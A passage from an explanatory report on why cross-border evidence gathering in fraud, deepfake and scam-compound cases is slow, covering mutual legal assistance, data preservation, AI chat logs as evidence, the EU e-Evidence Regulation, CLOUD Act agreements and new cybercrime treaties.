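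Parliament has since closed most of this gap. The new law makes it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent, according to Legal Line's *Protecting Victims Act*. Department of Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* reports that it became law on 18 June 2026 and that most of it took effect a month later. The new offence does not apply to the man in the example, because the Charter of Rights bars convicting anyone for an act that was not a crime when they did it. A Halifax officer could arrest someone who did the same thing today, but if that person used a foreign app to make the image, police might still be unable to act against the company behind it.

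Canadian law already covered computer-generated sexual images of children, but police often cannot find a suspect. According to the Government of Canada, police did not clear 94 percent of incidents involving online child sexual abuse and exploitation material in 2024, meaning they had identified no accused or lacked the evidence to proceed. For online sexual offences committed directly against children, such as luring, the figure was 76 percent. Some of the difference may come from the lack of contact between offender and child, which also makes AI-generated images hard to trace, though the 94 percent figure covers both real and AI-generated material.

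Canadian police have had some success working together on these cases. Project STEEL, which the RCMP jointly led, involved 63 law enforcement partners from across the country. The RCMP credits it with 106 arrests, the safeguarding of 37 children and the seizure of 1,132 devices in the year to March 2025. A joint operation lets one team develop leads and hand each one to a force with power to act at the suspect's address. The number of arrests does not show how many the forces would have made separately, but safeguarding 37 children is a more meaningful result than a count of reports or warnings.

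### India's courts move cases to one agency

India's constitution gives policing to the states. A police station can record a complaint about a crime committed elsewhere, but then passes the case to the station with jurisdiction there. The home ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre runs a national reporting portal and helpline but relies on state police to investigate.

"Digital arrest" scams tested this system. Scammers pose as police or judges on a video call, tell victims they are under investigation, and demand money to keep them out of jail. The scams work without AI, although face-swapping tools and AI-written documents would make the impersonation more convincing. In September 2025 an elderly couple lost their life savings to callers who posed as federal investigators and displayed forged Supreme Court orders. The couple complained to the real court, which opened its own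 case in October (Supreme Court of India, 2025).

The judges first asked every state for its case reports, saying they wanted "a uniform investigation" (The Hitavada's *All States, UTs get SC notices in suo moto case*, 2025). The court heard that victims had lost nearly ₹3,000 crore, or about $335 million (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Apex Court Hands CBI Nationwide Probe of $335 Million Digital Arrest Scams*). On 1 December it gave the investigation to the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), the federal agency the callers had been impersonating (Informist's *SC directs CBI to probe digital arrest scams*, 2025).

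The CBI normally needs a state's consent to investigate there. Several states run by opposition parties had withdrawn their general consent, according to Storyboard18's *Supreme Court grants CBI full authority to tackle nationwide 'digital arrest' scams* (2025). India's Supreme Court told states that had not consented to do so for offences under the country's information technology law. It also ordered online platforms to preserve data about devices the fraudsters had used and hand it over when the CBI needed it. The CBI could investigate bankers who had helped open accounts for the scams, and could ask INTERPOL for help.

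The order removed most of the legal obstacles inside India in a single day, which shows how much easier it is to fix fragmentation where one court can bind every authority. It did less to increase capacity. ANI reported that the court told the states to set up cybercrime centres quickly, but the states still have to find staff for them. Requiring state consent also gives a state government some protection from a federal agency controlled by its political opponents, and the order removed part of that protection for one kind of crime.

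### When Chinese police chase cases outside their area

Some local police in China have had too much reason to take cases from elsewhere, whereas Canadian and American forces often have too little. The Chinese call it "deep-sea fishing" when police go to another province, detain a businessperson and seize the company's money for their own government's benefit. Scholars told the business news outlet Caixin Global (2024) that the motive was income from confiscations and that internet crime created the opportunity by upsetting the traditional rules of jurisdiction. An online company has customers in every province, so police almost anywhere can find a local link to it.

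Sinopsis' *Deep-Sea Fishing*, a critical analysis, quotes a December 2024 commentary against this abuse in the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*. The analysis blames the lack of a free press, civil society and independent courts, which would explain why the abuse has been so hard to stop even though the leadership condemns it. An's *Illegal Cross-Province Arrests in China Spark Debate on Profit-Driven Enforcement* described public concern after two officers from Zhejiang province arrested an entrepreneur in another province without authorisation. Caixin Global (2024) reported that more than 17,000 cases of unlawfully prolonged seizure of company assets were under special supervision in 2024, though that figure is not limited to seizures by police from elsewhere.

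In March 2025 China's Ministry of Public Security introduced rules for company crimes that span provinces, including online crimes. Under these rules, described in Rouse's *Jurisdictional Challenges in China's Criminal Enforcement Landscape* (2025), police in the place where most of the crime happened generally take the case. If that place is unclear, police where the company is located take it, and the ministry settles disputes. The rules thus assign each case to a police force, which Canada's arrangements often fail to do. The Supreme People's Procuratorate, China's top prosecution office, extended its own campaign against the practice into 2026. Its *SPP outlines plans to deepen supervision* (2026) praises the first year's achievements but gives no figures.

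The rules also make it harder for victims to get police to take their cases. Rouse, a consultancy that helps brand owners pursue counterfeiters, points out that some of its clients' cases crossed provincial lines for good reasons, since local police might lack expertise or protect a local business. Since the rules came in, police have become more cautious about accepting cases and ask for more evidence, and some want the complainant to buy a significant quantity of the suspect goods first. Complainants may still choose among police forces when the suspect is an individual trader, such as an online seller or the owner of an underground factory. A victim of a larger company has fewer other forces to approach if the police in that company's home city don't want the case.

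## Why does it take so long to get evidence from another country?

Suppose the bookkeeper's local police take her case, and the messaging service she used is American. The police want the caller's login records and his messages to other victims. The company may hand over the login records if the police ask. To get the messages, they need mutual legal assistance (MLA), because American law generally bars companies from giving the contents of messages to a foreign government without an American warrant.

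### The route a request takes

An officer drafts the request with a prosecutor. It has to set out the facts, the offence, the account and why the records matter, in enough detail for a lawyer abroad who doesn't know the case. Few officers do this often. The *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), from the EU's police and judicial cooperation agencies, Europol and Eurojust, includes a survey of 197 police officers in EU countries, 42 percent of whom had never been trained in requesting data from abroad. Technology companies told the two agencies that officers often write to the wrong legal entity, give an identifier that fits more than one user, or ask for a "full dump" of an account. An MLA request with the same faults may pass through several offices before anyone notices them.

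The request then goes to Canada's central authority, at the Department of Justice, which checks it against the treaty with the United States and sends it on or returns it for more detail. This request doesn't need to be translated, but a request to the scam compound's country probably would, and so would the reply. If no treaty applies, a court may have to send a letter rogatory, a formal request to a foreign court that usually goes through embassies. The State Department's *Preparation of Letters Rogatory*, a page archived in 2008, warned that this could take a year or more.

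In Washington the request goes to the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, the American central authority. A lawyer there checks that it satisfies the treaty and American law. The main test for the contents of messages is probable cause, which means the request must give facts that make it reasonably likely that this account holds evidence of this crime. The bookkeeper's story would probably be enough for the caller's account, but it might not be enough for every account he ever wrote to. Courts in many countries apply a different standard, so foreign police leave out facts that an American judge needs, and the lawyer has to write back for them. The question goes back through the foreign central authority to the officer, who may be busy with something else by then. Canada's standard for a search warrant is close to probable cause, so Canadian police should have less of this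 trouble than most.

A federal court then has to issue the warrant. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Criminal Division’s Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021) explains that prosecutors once had to apply in the district where the evidence was, so a request for records from several companies could involve several prosecutors' offices. Since a 2009 change in the law, a court in Washington can handle the whole request. An FBI agent swears to the facts in the application and serves the warrant on the company. Prosecutors often also ask the court to forbid the company from telling its customer. When the Justice Department changed its policy on these gag orders in October 2017, the Office of International Affairs stopped sending cases to prosecutors in northern California, where many of the companies are based, until it had agreed on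 a new approval procedure.

Once the company hands over its records, FBI contractors remove everything the warrant does not cover. This takes longer if the account is large or the messages are in a foreign language. The evidence then goes back through both central authorities to the officer.

### Where the months go

A lawyer could probably do the legal work on a simple request in a few days, and most of the remaining time is spent waiting. In 2013 the US Justice Department's Office of International Affairs had about 4,500 foreign requests pending, and each of its attorneys carried an average of 264 cases. Requests "often languished for years", according to the department's inspector general, because American officials put extraditions and their own prosecutors' cases first. That year Latvia's prosecutor general held a press conference to complain about the delays.

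In 2015 the federal prosecutors' office in Washington received funding for eight extra staff to handle foreign requests, but it assigned none of them to that work exclusively and continued to put domestic cases first. The Office of International Affairs stopped sending the prosecutors' office requests for electronic evidence at the end of 2019.

Capacity was also a problem. Congress at first gave extra money to the FBI and the prosecutors but none to the Office of International Affairs, which relied on its existing budget and a one-time transfer until 2019. The Justice Department also spent $3.57 million on a new case-tracking system and then abandoned it.

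The best-known estimate of the delay dates from 2014, when the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *T-CY assessment report*, which drew on replies from 42 states, put the usual wait at 6 to 24 months. The committee represents the parties to the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, the main treaty on the subject until the UN's takes effect. Parts of the American process have since become much faster. The FBI used to take 12 to 18 months on average to deliver results, and a dedicated unit cut that to about four months between December 2016 and May 2020. That figure is for a single item, such as one account or one interview, and a request may contain several. It also excludes the time a request spends with the lawyers in Washington and the authorities abroad.

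Demand has also risen, with the Office of International Affairs opening nearly 70 percent more cases in 2020 than in 2014. The Justice Department Criminal Division's *Performance Budget FY 2027 Congressional Submission* says that the office "cannot keep up with the ever-growing demand" and warns of longer response times. The department has an incentive to exaggerate in a budget request, but former government lawyers gave a similar account in Bloomberg Law's *Global Crime Surge Strains Unheralded Justice Department Unit* (2024). The office can still take on a huge case when it is important enough, though an $80,000 romance fraud is unlikely to get that attention. In the hunt for Mohamed Amra, a drug trafficker whose escape from custody left two French officials dead, the office carried out dozens of French requests covering more than 175 accounts.

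Prosecutors and judges in Europe still complain mainly about how long MLA takes. Europol and Eurojust collected 63 replies from judicial authorities, covering every EU country, and asked for the three main problems with MLA in 2024. For requests to countries outside the EU, 73 percent named the length of the process and 37 percent said that replies were often partial. For requests within the EU, where most countries use a quicker instrument with deadlines, 38 percent named the length of MLA. These are opinions from about two people per country, and they don't measure how long a typical request takes. Only 14 percent named the difficulty of drafting a request to a non-EU country, while the American auditors thought that better-prepared requests would save a good deal of time, so each side probably notices the other's delays more than its own.

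### A log that lasts 90 days

Delay does the most harm when the evidence is deleted before investigators can get it. Canada has no national minimum period for keeping communications data, and Canadian authorities told Europol and Eurojust that large providers tend to keep it for 90 days to several years, depending on the type of data.

Suppose the American messaging service keeps login records for 90 days. One evening the caller's VPN fails, and the service records his real internet address. The bookkeeper complains to police 30 days later, Canada sends its mutual legal assistance (MLA) request 30 days after that, and the answer takes 300 days. The warrant reaches the company 240 days after Canada sends the request.

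| Day | Without a preservation order | With a preservation order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Service records the address | Service records the address |
| 30 | Bookkeeper complains | Bookkeeper complains |
| 35 | Nothing happens | Company copies the record |
| 60 | Canada sends the MLA request | Canada sends the MLA request |
| 90 | Company deletes the record | Company deletes the original and keeps the copy |
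| 300 | Warrant arrives, but the record has gone | Company hands over the copy |
| 360 | Police learn that the record has gone | Police receive the record |

Without a preservation order, the record disappears 210 days before the warrant arrives. US authorities would have had to serve the warrant within 30 days of Canada's request to save it. Even if their whole process took only the four months that the FBI now averages for its own part, the warrant would be 90 days late.

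A preservation order requires a company to keep data until a production order or MLA request arrives. Canadian police can ask American authorities for one through 24-hour contact points in both countries, or they can ask the company itself. It normally needs no judge, because the company does not yet disclose anything. In this example, the company has to keep the copy for 265 days. American law obliges it to do so for 90 days, and for another 90 if the authorities ask again, which lasts only until day 215. Under the Convention on Cybercrime, which Canada and the United States have both joined, data should stay preserved once the MLA request has arrived until the receiving state decides on it, but this depends on officials in Washington keeping the hold in place.

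Preserving the record doesn't speed up the answer. On day 360 the police learn which internet address the caller was using almost a year earlier. They then have to ask an internet provider in the compound's country which customer had that address, but the provider may have deleted its records. Swiss law, for example, requires providers to keep such data for six months and Serbian law for twelve. Under the Swiss rule, the provider could have deleted the customer's name by about day 180. The police could not have asked the provider to preserve it, because until day 360 they did not know which provider to ask.

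If a state is preserving data for another state and finds that a provider in a third country carried the communication, Article 30 of the Convention on Cybercrime requires it to quickly disclose enough to identify that provider. This lets police start the next request sooner, though the third country may not have joined the treaty.

Many European authorities have lost evidence in this way. In 2024, 41 percent of judicial respondents requested data that was no longer available, while 43 percent made no data requests of this kind. Among those who did make requests, about 72 percent therefore had the problem at least once. Of that group, 34 percent said it had significantly affected the outcome of a case.

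Europol and Eurojust's survey question, though, was about data that was already gone when the authorities *submitted* the request, so faster processing in Washington could not have saved it. The delay came in the weeks before the victim complained, or while police were working out what to ask for, so the remedy is an earlier preservation order or a longer retention period.

Longer retention means keeping records on everybody in case a few become suspects. The EU's highest court struck down the EU's data retention law in 2014 and has since allowed national laws only within limits. In April 2024 it ruled that countries may require internet providers to keep every customer's IP address to fight crime, provided the addresses are stored separately from other data so that nobody can draw precise conclusions about people's private lives. The European Commission has been considering new common rules.

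### Asking the company instead

Most police avoid MLA when they can. In 2014 the Cybercrime Convention Committee found that police forces shared data informally 10 to 50 times as often as states used MLA, and that investigators often abandoned cases that would have needed it. In the 2025 survey, 57 percent of EU officers said they had mostly sent requests directly to companies, which can choose to release data such as a subscriber's name, phone number or login times.

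Companies usually agree to requests for evidence. Europol and Eurojust counted 303,289 requests from EU authorities to eight companies in 2024, and 76 percent succeeded, the highest rate since they began counting in 2018. But each company sets its own definition of success, and some may count a partial answer. The result also depends heavily on Google and Meta, which received 82 percent of the requests and had success rates of 83 and 74 percent, respectively. Reddit's rate was 10 percent. If all eight companies are weighted equally, the average falls to 55 percent, which is probably a better guide for an officer writing to a small firm for the first time.

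Companies will also act fast if somebody's life is in danger. EU authorities sent 28,608 emergency requests in 2024, 32 percent more than the year before. Few frauds qualify, although one might if the victim is threatening suicide.

Evidence that a company provides voluntarily may still be unusable at trial. Fourteen EU countries let their authorities collect evidence by asking foreign companies directly, four do not, and the law in the other nine neither allows nor forbids it. Canadian authorities said the main complication was getting a sworn statement that the records were authentic. The town's police might therefore learn the caller's phone number in a week and then need mutual legal assistance (MLA) to prove it in court. Because the same case may need both a direct request and MLA, the success rate of direct requests cannot simply replace the figures on delay.

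### Prompts as evidence

An AI company may hold a user's prompts, the model's replies, uploaded images, and login and payment records. These could be unusually valuable in a scam case. Compound workers paste victims' messages into ChatGPT, so one account could contain conversations with victims in several countries and connect complaints that different police forces had filed separately. The prompts might also show intent, for example if a worker asked for a more convincing excuse to delay a withdrawal.

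Police have only begun to look to AI platforms for evidence. Asked to choose up to five types of online service that mattered most to their investigations, 8 percent of EU officers chose AI platforms, up from none a year earlier, while 65 percent chose social media and 54 percent chose cryptocurrency exchanges. One reason is probably that investigators don't know there is an AI account to ask about, since neither the victim nor the AI company may have noticed anything. Police might learn of the account from a seized phone or a card payment, but by then they may already have a suspect.

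If they do find one, prompts and replies probably count legally as contents, so foreign police would need MLA and an American warrant to get them from an American company. A company might volunteer the login records, but the 76 percent success rate doesn't show how often, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the eight companies. Google was, with 146,671 requests, but that figure does not separate its Gemini chatbot from its other services, such as Gmail and YouTube. OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests, and OpenAI's for 2024 were much smaller than Google's.

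How long a chat is kept can depend on a setting that the user controls. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep chats for up to five years if consumers let it train models on them, and would continue to keep them for 30 days if they refused. If a 30-day period applied to the caller's chats, anything he wrote on day 0 would be deleted on the day the bookkeeper went to the police. If he had agreed to training, even an MLA request that took ten months would arrive in time, but scammers who think about this will presumably refuse.

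AI companies can keep more data if a court orders them to. In May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright case brought by newspapers. The order lasted for months and covered the private chats of a vast number of people who had nothing to do with the case. A preservation order for one suspect's account would be far less intrusive, but police have to know which account to name.

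None of this helps when the software runs on the offender's own computer, as many face-swapping tools and open models can. In that case no company has a log, and the evidence is on a machine inside the compound, where only the local police can seize it.

### What the checks protect

The case for a slow process is that somebody outside the requesting government reads the request and can refuse it, and some requests deserve refusal. When states told the Cybercrime Convention Committee what crimes lay behind their requests for data, most named fraud or violence, but the Philippines, Portugal, Slovakia and Turkey also mentioned defamation and libel. If a government asked for the emails of an exiled reporter who had written that one of its ministers took bribes, an American lawyer applying the probable cause test and the constitutional protection of free speech should turn the request down. In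 the EU survey, 6 percent of judicial authorities listed American free-speech law among their main problems with MLA, though the people whose accounts they wanted may not have considered it a problem.

Chat logs are especially sensitive because people tell chatbots about their health, their legal troubles and their politics. When a company receives a direct request for data, its staff must decide whether to comply, and they first have to verify that the request really comes from the police. Several companies raised this concern with Europol and Eurojust, and with reason. Bloomberg News reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who sent forged emergency requests.

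But the protection comes from the check, and a request gets no extra scrutiny while it sits in a pile for eight months. The FBI's average wait fell from at least a year to about four months under the same probable cause standard, so most of the earlier wait at that stage protected nobody. A slow procedure may discourage some governments from sending trivial or political requests in bulk, but it is a poor filter because a small-town fraud detective is more likely to give up than a security service with a grudge.

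Courts have started to require stricter approval for more revealing data. In the same judgment of April 2024, the EU's highest court said that police do not need a judge's approval if they only want the name behind an IP address they suspect was used in an offence. If the data would reveal a person's private life, as detailed traffic and location records can, a court or independent body must normally approve first. Under that approach, the bookkeeper's police could get a subscriber's name quickly but would still need a judge's approval to read his prompts. The approach gives less protection to a dissident who posts under a false name, because the name is what the dissident most needs to keep secret.

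## Do the newer evidence laws shorten the wait?

Since 2018 governments have drawn up four instruments that let police avoid mutual legal assistance (MLA) or that improve it. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation and the agreements that the United States signs under its CLOUD Act are in use. The Second Additional Protocol to the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime and the UN Convention against Cybercrime have not taken effect. Canada is not part of either system in use, so none of the four can help the bookkeeper's police today.

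| | EU e-Evidence Regulation | CLOUD Act agreements | Second Additional Protocol | UN Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on MLA | Order goes straight to the company | Order goes straight to the company | Direct requests for names; faster requests between governments for the rest | Keeps MLA, with common rules and 24-hour contacts |
| Who can use it | 26 EU states | UK and Australia, and the US in return | States that ratify | States that ratify |
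| Deadline | 10 days; 8 hours in an emergency | Set in each order | 30 days for a company to answer; up to about 90 through governments | None |
| Main safeguard | Judge approves the most revealing requests | Serious crimes only, with independent review | Company may decline; its government may insist on notice | Requested state may refuse |
| Status, December 2026 | Applied since 18 August 2026 | In force | 4 of 5 ratifications | 3 of 40 ratifications |

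### Ten days in the European Union

A French prosecutor who wanted to compel a company in Ireland to hand over records used to send a request to the Irish authorities, who examined it and then approached the company. Now the prosecutor can send a binding European Production Order directly to the company. The company has 10 days to answer, or 8 hours in an emergency, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026). Every provider that offers services in the EU must have an establishment there or appoint a legal representative, a person or firm that receives orders on its behalf. A company that ignores an order risks a fine of up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover.

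The approval an order needs depends on how revealing the data is. A prosecutor can order a customer's name or the internet address behind an account. A judge must approve an order for the contents of messages or for traffic data, such as who wrote to whom and when, and the offence must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Authorities can also send a European Preservation Order, which requires the company to keep data for 60 days, and can extend it by 30 days if necessary.

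Suppose the bookkeeper lived in Lyon instead of Canada, and the messaging service had its legal representative in Dublin. She complains on day 30, as before, and the prosecutor takes 15 days to prepare an order for the caller's login address. The police have the address by day 55, before the service deletes the record on day 90. If the caller's internet provider keeps customer records for six months, the French police still have about four months to ask for his name. The Canadian police in the earlier example waited until day 360, which was too late to ask.

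The man's messages are harder to get if the service is American. The company can object that US law still requires an American warrant. A court in the prosecutor's own country then weighs the conflict, so a French judge could order a company to do something American law forbids. An agreement between the EU and the United States would remove the problem, but ComplexDiscovery describes the talks as stalled. Washington wants a framework followed by deals with individual member states, while the EU insists on one agreement for all of them.

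### An uneven start

Denmark is not part of the system because it has an opt-out from EU justice law. The other 26 states had until 18 February 2026 to pass national laws on legal representatives. On 27 March the European Commission sent letters of formal notice, the first step in legal action against a member state, to 22 governments that had not reported complete laws. Germany, Italy, Croatia and Slovakia did not receive letters.

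The Regulation applies directly, so a missing national law does not make an order invalid. But national laws determine who receives orders and who punishes companies that ignore them. Portugal published its law on 20 August, two days after the Regulation began to apply, and gave providers six months to appoint somebody to receive orders, according to The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026). Some providers there may therefore have no appointed recipient until February 2027. The computer system for sending orders was also late, and companies still could not register on it in February 2026. It can carry only 25 megabytes at a time.

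Most police officers knew little about the new law. In a survey that Europol and Eurojust ran between August and November 2025, 8 percent of the EU officers surveyed, about 16 people, were very familiar with it and 40 percent did not know it at all. Of those who had heard of it, 24 percent expected to get evidence faster, 16 percent expected new difficulties, and more than half had no view. Officers have probably learned more since then, though some training came late. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* records a course in Milan for 150 Italian judges and prosecutors that began on 30 September, six weeks after the law began to apply.

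Ireland expects a heavy load of orders because so many technology companies have their European base there, as The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) also describes. It is setting up an office to handle them. Companies told Europol and Eurojust that the law would bring legal certainty but that they could not predict how many orders they would receive. A Danish officer worried that companies would handle binding orders before the voluntary requests on which Danish police rely heavily. Canadian police have reason to share this concern.

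Eurojust has opened an e-Evidence Hub that helps prosecutors draft orders and brings authorities together when they disagree. There are no public figures yet on how many orders prosecutors have sent or how often companies have met the 10-day deadline. The argument that the Regulation speeds up access to evidence therefore still depends on the deadline and on the assumption that companies will take the fines seriously.

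### Agreements with Washington

The CLOUD Act, passed in 2018, confirmed that American authorities can order a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. It also allows the US government to sign agreements with foreign governments that lift the bar on giving them message contents. *Cross-border data collection in transnational crime control* (Vu and Tran, 2026) lists only the United Kingdom and Australia as having qualified, with Canada and the EU still negotiating. The British agreement took effect in October 2022 and the Australian one in January 2024.

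Under such an agreement, a British order goes to the American company without an American judge reviewing it. The order must concern a serious crime and name a particular person, account or device, and a court or other independent authority must be able to review it. It cannot target Americans, collect data in bulk or infringe American free-speech protections. If the bookkeeper lived in Leeds, her police could in principle get the caller's messages without meeting the American standard of probable cause.

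The British agreement has been used heavily, almost entirely by British authorities. The US Justice Department told Congress in late 2024 that British authorities had sent American companies more than 20,000 requests in two years, while American authorities had sent British companies 63. But well over 99 percent of the British requests were for live interception, which the United States had not offered through MLA. The figures therefore show that companies will answer foreign orders in large numbers, but give little evidence of how much sooner a fraud detective now gets stored messages.

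### Treaties without enough ratifications

The Second Additional Protocol would let police send requests directly to foreign companies only for the least sensitive data. They could ask a company to identify a subscriber, or ask a registrar who registered a web domain (Cami and Karsai, 2025, *International Cooperation Mechanisms in Criminal Justice*). Requests for traffic data and message contents would still go through governments, with deadlines for traffic data. If a company declined a direct request, police would have to use the government channel. The company's own state may also require notice of these requests. Hungary and Costa Rica did so when they ratified, and both require a prosecutor or other independent authority to issue or supervise the order, according to Overheid.nl's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*.

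Europol and Eurojust expected this protocol to take effect in August 2026. It needs five ratifications, and Costa Rica's in April was the fourth. Once in force, it will apply only between states that have ratified it. Canada and the United States have signed but not ratified it, so the bookkeeper's police would gain nothing until both ratified.

The UN Convention is further from taking effect. It had 96 signatories and three ratifications on 4 December 2026 (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The United States, home to many of the companies that hold the evidence, has not signed, and told The Record after the signing ceremony that it was still reviewing the treaty. The Convention would give states with no treaty between them a common basis for requesting evidence, and its 24-hour contact points could get data preserved quickly. But it sets no deadline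 for handing the data over, so a slow central authority could still hold up requests.

Not all three ratifications cover the whole Convention. Gulf Today's *65 countries sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025) describes it as the first international treaty to treat sharing intimate images without consent as an offence. Qatar ratified in February 2026 but refused to be bound by the article on that offence or by the articles on child sexual abuse material and grooming, citing Islamic law and its social values. A foreign request to Qatar about AI-generated abuse images would therefore depend on what Qatar's own law forbids.

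### Do these laws cover AI companies?

None of the four has a category for AI companies, so the answer depends on general definitions. Article 3 of the EU Regulation covers communications and domain-name services. It also covers other online services that let users communicate with each other, or that store or process data for users, provided that storage is a defining part of the service. Chatbot users communicate with the company's software, not another user, so chatbots usually don't qualify as services that let users communicate with each other, though group chats might.

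The storage test is more promising. A chatbot that keeps each user's past conversations and files probably passes it, as do an image generator with a saved gallery and a model host, a site where people upload AI models for others to download. A site that turns a photograph into a fake nude, returns the picture and deletes it probably fails, though police have good reason to investigate such sites. The definition also excludes financial services, so the Regulation does not cover banks and may not cover the cryptocurrency exchange that received the bookkeeper's money.

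American law is broader. The CLOUD Act applies to providers of "electronic communication" and "remote computing" services, and US law defines the latter as computer storage or processing offered to the public. Turning a prompt into text or one photograph into another is processing in the ordinary sense. Chatbots, model hosts and image generators open to the public should therefore count as remote computing services even if they store nothing, although they would then have little to hand over.

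The Second Additional Protocol and the UN Convention share a definition that covers anyone who gives users "the ability to communicate" through a computer system, as well as companies that process or store data for such a service or its users. Neither text requires that users communicate with a human, so a chatbot company has a weak argument that the definition excludes it. The argument is stronger for a company whose image generator only edits pictures.

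These distinctions hardly matter for mutual legal assistance (MLA), because a state can use its ordinary powers to obtain data from any company on its territory and pass it to the state that asked. If an AI company falls outside the definitions, foreign authorities cannot get its data through the fast direct orders, but they can still request it through the slow MLA process.

### Objections to direct orders

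Alexandersson (2026), in *Nu kan utländska myndigheter begära ut din persondata* ("Now foreign authorities can request your personal data"), argues that the EU system relies on naive trust between member states. A Swedish company may have to hand over data about conduct that is legal in Sweden, often without any Swedish authority knowing. This is correct for names and internet addresses. An order for traffic data or contents normally requires notice to the state where the company receives it, and that state can refuse. No notice is required if the offence took place in the ordering state and the suspect lives there.

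The usual reply is that every EU state is bound by the same charter of rights, and that the company can object if an order threatens press freedom or manifestly breaches fundamental rights. It must preserve the data while the authorities decide. But a small company is badly placed to defend its users, because it has ten days, receives a short certificate instead of the case file, and could be fined.

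Still, the objection should be weighed against earlier practice. EU police seeking names and addresses already bypassed the other state whenever a company agreed to a direct request, as companies usually did. The Regulation adds approval by a prosecutor or judge and removes the company's freedom to refuse. That freedom protected users mainly at companies that often refused, such as Reddit.

Critics of the UN Convention worry more about who will use it. Human Rights Watch, quoted by Techdirt (2025), points out that states must share electronic evidence for any offence that carries at least four years in prison, and that some governments punish criticism, protest or same-sex relationships that severely. Thailand, for example, can imprison people for fifteen years for criticising the king.

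Defenders reply that the treaty is much narrower than its sponsors wanted. Russia, China and others asked for a long list of extra offences, including speech that officials consider extremist, but according to Just Security, negotiators never adopted the list. The Convention also does not oblige states to store everybody's internet traffic, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against extremism*. A state can also refuse a request for lack of dual criminality, so Canadian officials could turn down a Thai request about a critic of the king, but they would not have to. The protection depends on the officials who receive the request. It is weakest between two governments that punish the same dissent, and those governments could already help each other without a treaty.

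Nick Ashton-Hart, who represented an industry group in the negotiations, told Lawfare that the private sector holds the data and that governments should not expect it to cooperate much with a treaty it considers harmful. He called the treaty "a secret data access system". Companies can resist voluntary requests more easily than a binding order from their own government.

The list of offences may still grow. Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a protocol to the Convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that China wants to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI and to make technical support and payment firms liable if they should have known they were serving criminals. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI and adds a catch-all for other harmful acts online.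 The EU and the United Kingdom want proof of a gap before anyone adds an offence, and Anjum and Abdalla point out that the existing wording already applies to crimes committed with AI.

The Convention does seem to have gaps on fake nudes and on software designed for fraud. China's proposal on firms that should have known might reach the seller of the face-swapping tool. But a government could use the proposed offence of AI falsehood against a satirical video, and the two gaps can be closed without that offence.

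### Countries outside all four systems

None of the newer systems yet covers the main countries that host scam compounds. Cambodia, Laos and the Philippines signed the UN Convention in October 2025 but had not ratified it, and Myanmar had not signed, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. None of the four has signed the Second Additional Protocol or has a CLOUD Act agreement. Only the Philippines has joined the original Convention on Cybercrime, so foreign police can ask the country's 24-hour contact point to have data preserved.

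Southeast Asian states signed their own MLA treaty in 2004, and Vu and Tran advise them to improve existing cooperation before copying the American or European model. Canada and France cannot use that treaty, but they can send ordinary MLA requests under an older UN convention on organised crime that all four countries have joined. A French detective who learned on day 55 that the caller had used a Cambodian internet provider would have to request the customer's name under that convention, and the provider might no longer have it when the request arrived.

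## What happened when Southeast Asian governments moved against scam compounds?

Authorities in Cambodia and Myanmar can raid scam compounds on their own territory without a treaty, whereas foreign police may never get records out of either country in time. Since 2023 they have raided hundreds of compounds, and most of Cambodia's large ones now appear to be empty. But few of the people who owned or protected them have gone on trial, and some of the scam teams have reappeared in other countries.

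### Why compounds sit where they do

A scam compound needs buildings, electricity, fast internet and officials who will leave it alone. A special economic zone, where a government relaxes taxes and rules to attract investors, can offer all of these. In *Cybercrimes, Human Trafficking, and Cryptocurrency in Southeast Asia’s Special Economic Zones*, Bruno (2026) describes the Golden Triangle zone in Laos as a semi-autonomous enclave with its own security force and border controls. The United States has sanctioned Zhao Wei, the Chinese businessman who runs the zone, for trafficking and money laundering, but Laos gave him a state medal in 2024.

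Many compounds started as casinos. Loughlin (2025) explains in *Cracking Southeast Asia's Scam Economy* that Chinese investors put money into the region's casinos and property after 2010, partly to get unregistered wealth away from Beijing's anti-corruption campaign. When the pandemic stopped tourism, owners turned the buildings into scam compounds and staffed them with trafficked workers.

The protection scam compounds receive depends on who holds power locally. In Myanmar's borderlands, armed groups collect taxes, license businesses and run their own police. The Karen Border Guard Force, a militia that is formally part of the army but acts largely on its own, joined Chinese investors to build Shwe Kokko, a walled town of casinos and scam operations near the Thai border. The profits paid for the militia's weapons and recruits. In Cambodia, politically connected businessmen owned many of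 the sites, and investigators dropped cases or never opened them.

Bruno puts the income from compounds at more than 40 percent of Cambodia's gross domestic product and more than 30 percent of Laos's. These figures probably overstate how much either economy depends on scams, because they appear to compare criminals' takings with national output, and much of the money leaves the country. But even a small share of such sums would give officials a strong reason to protect a compound.

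A border location also puts compounds outside the jurisdiction of police on the other side. Thai officers could see the compounds around the Myanmar town of Myawaddy from across the river, but they had no authority to enter them.

### Myanmar: Kokang, Myawaddy and KK Park

China acted first, in Kokang, a largely ethnic Chinese region of Myanmar's Shan State on the Chinese border. A few families allied with Myanmar's army controlled both the local administration and the compounds, and many of the people they defrauded or held captive were Chinese. In October 2023 an ethnic armed group attacked to retake the territory, which it had lost to the army years before, and promised to wipe out the scam compounds. Many analysts think Beijing at least tolerated the attack. Chinese police published arrest warrants for members of the ruling families in the following weeks, and the armed group took Laukkai,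 the regional capital, in January 2024.

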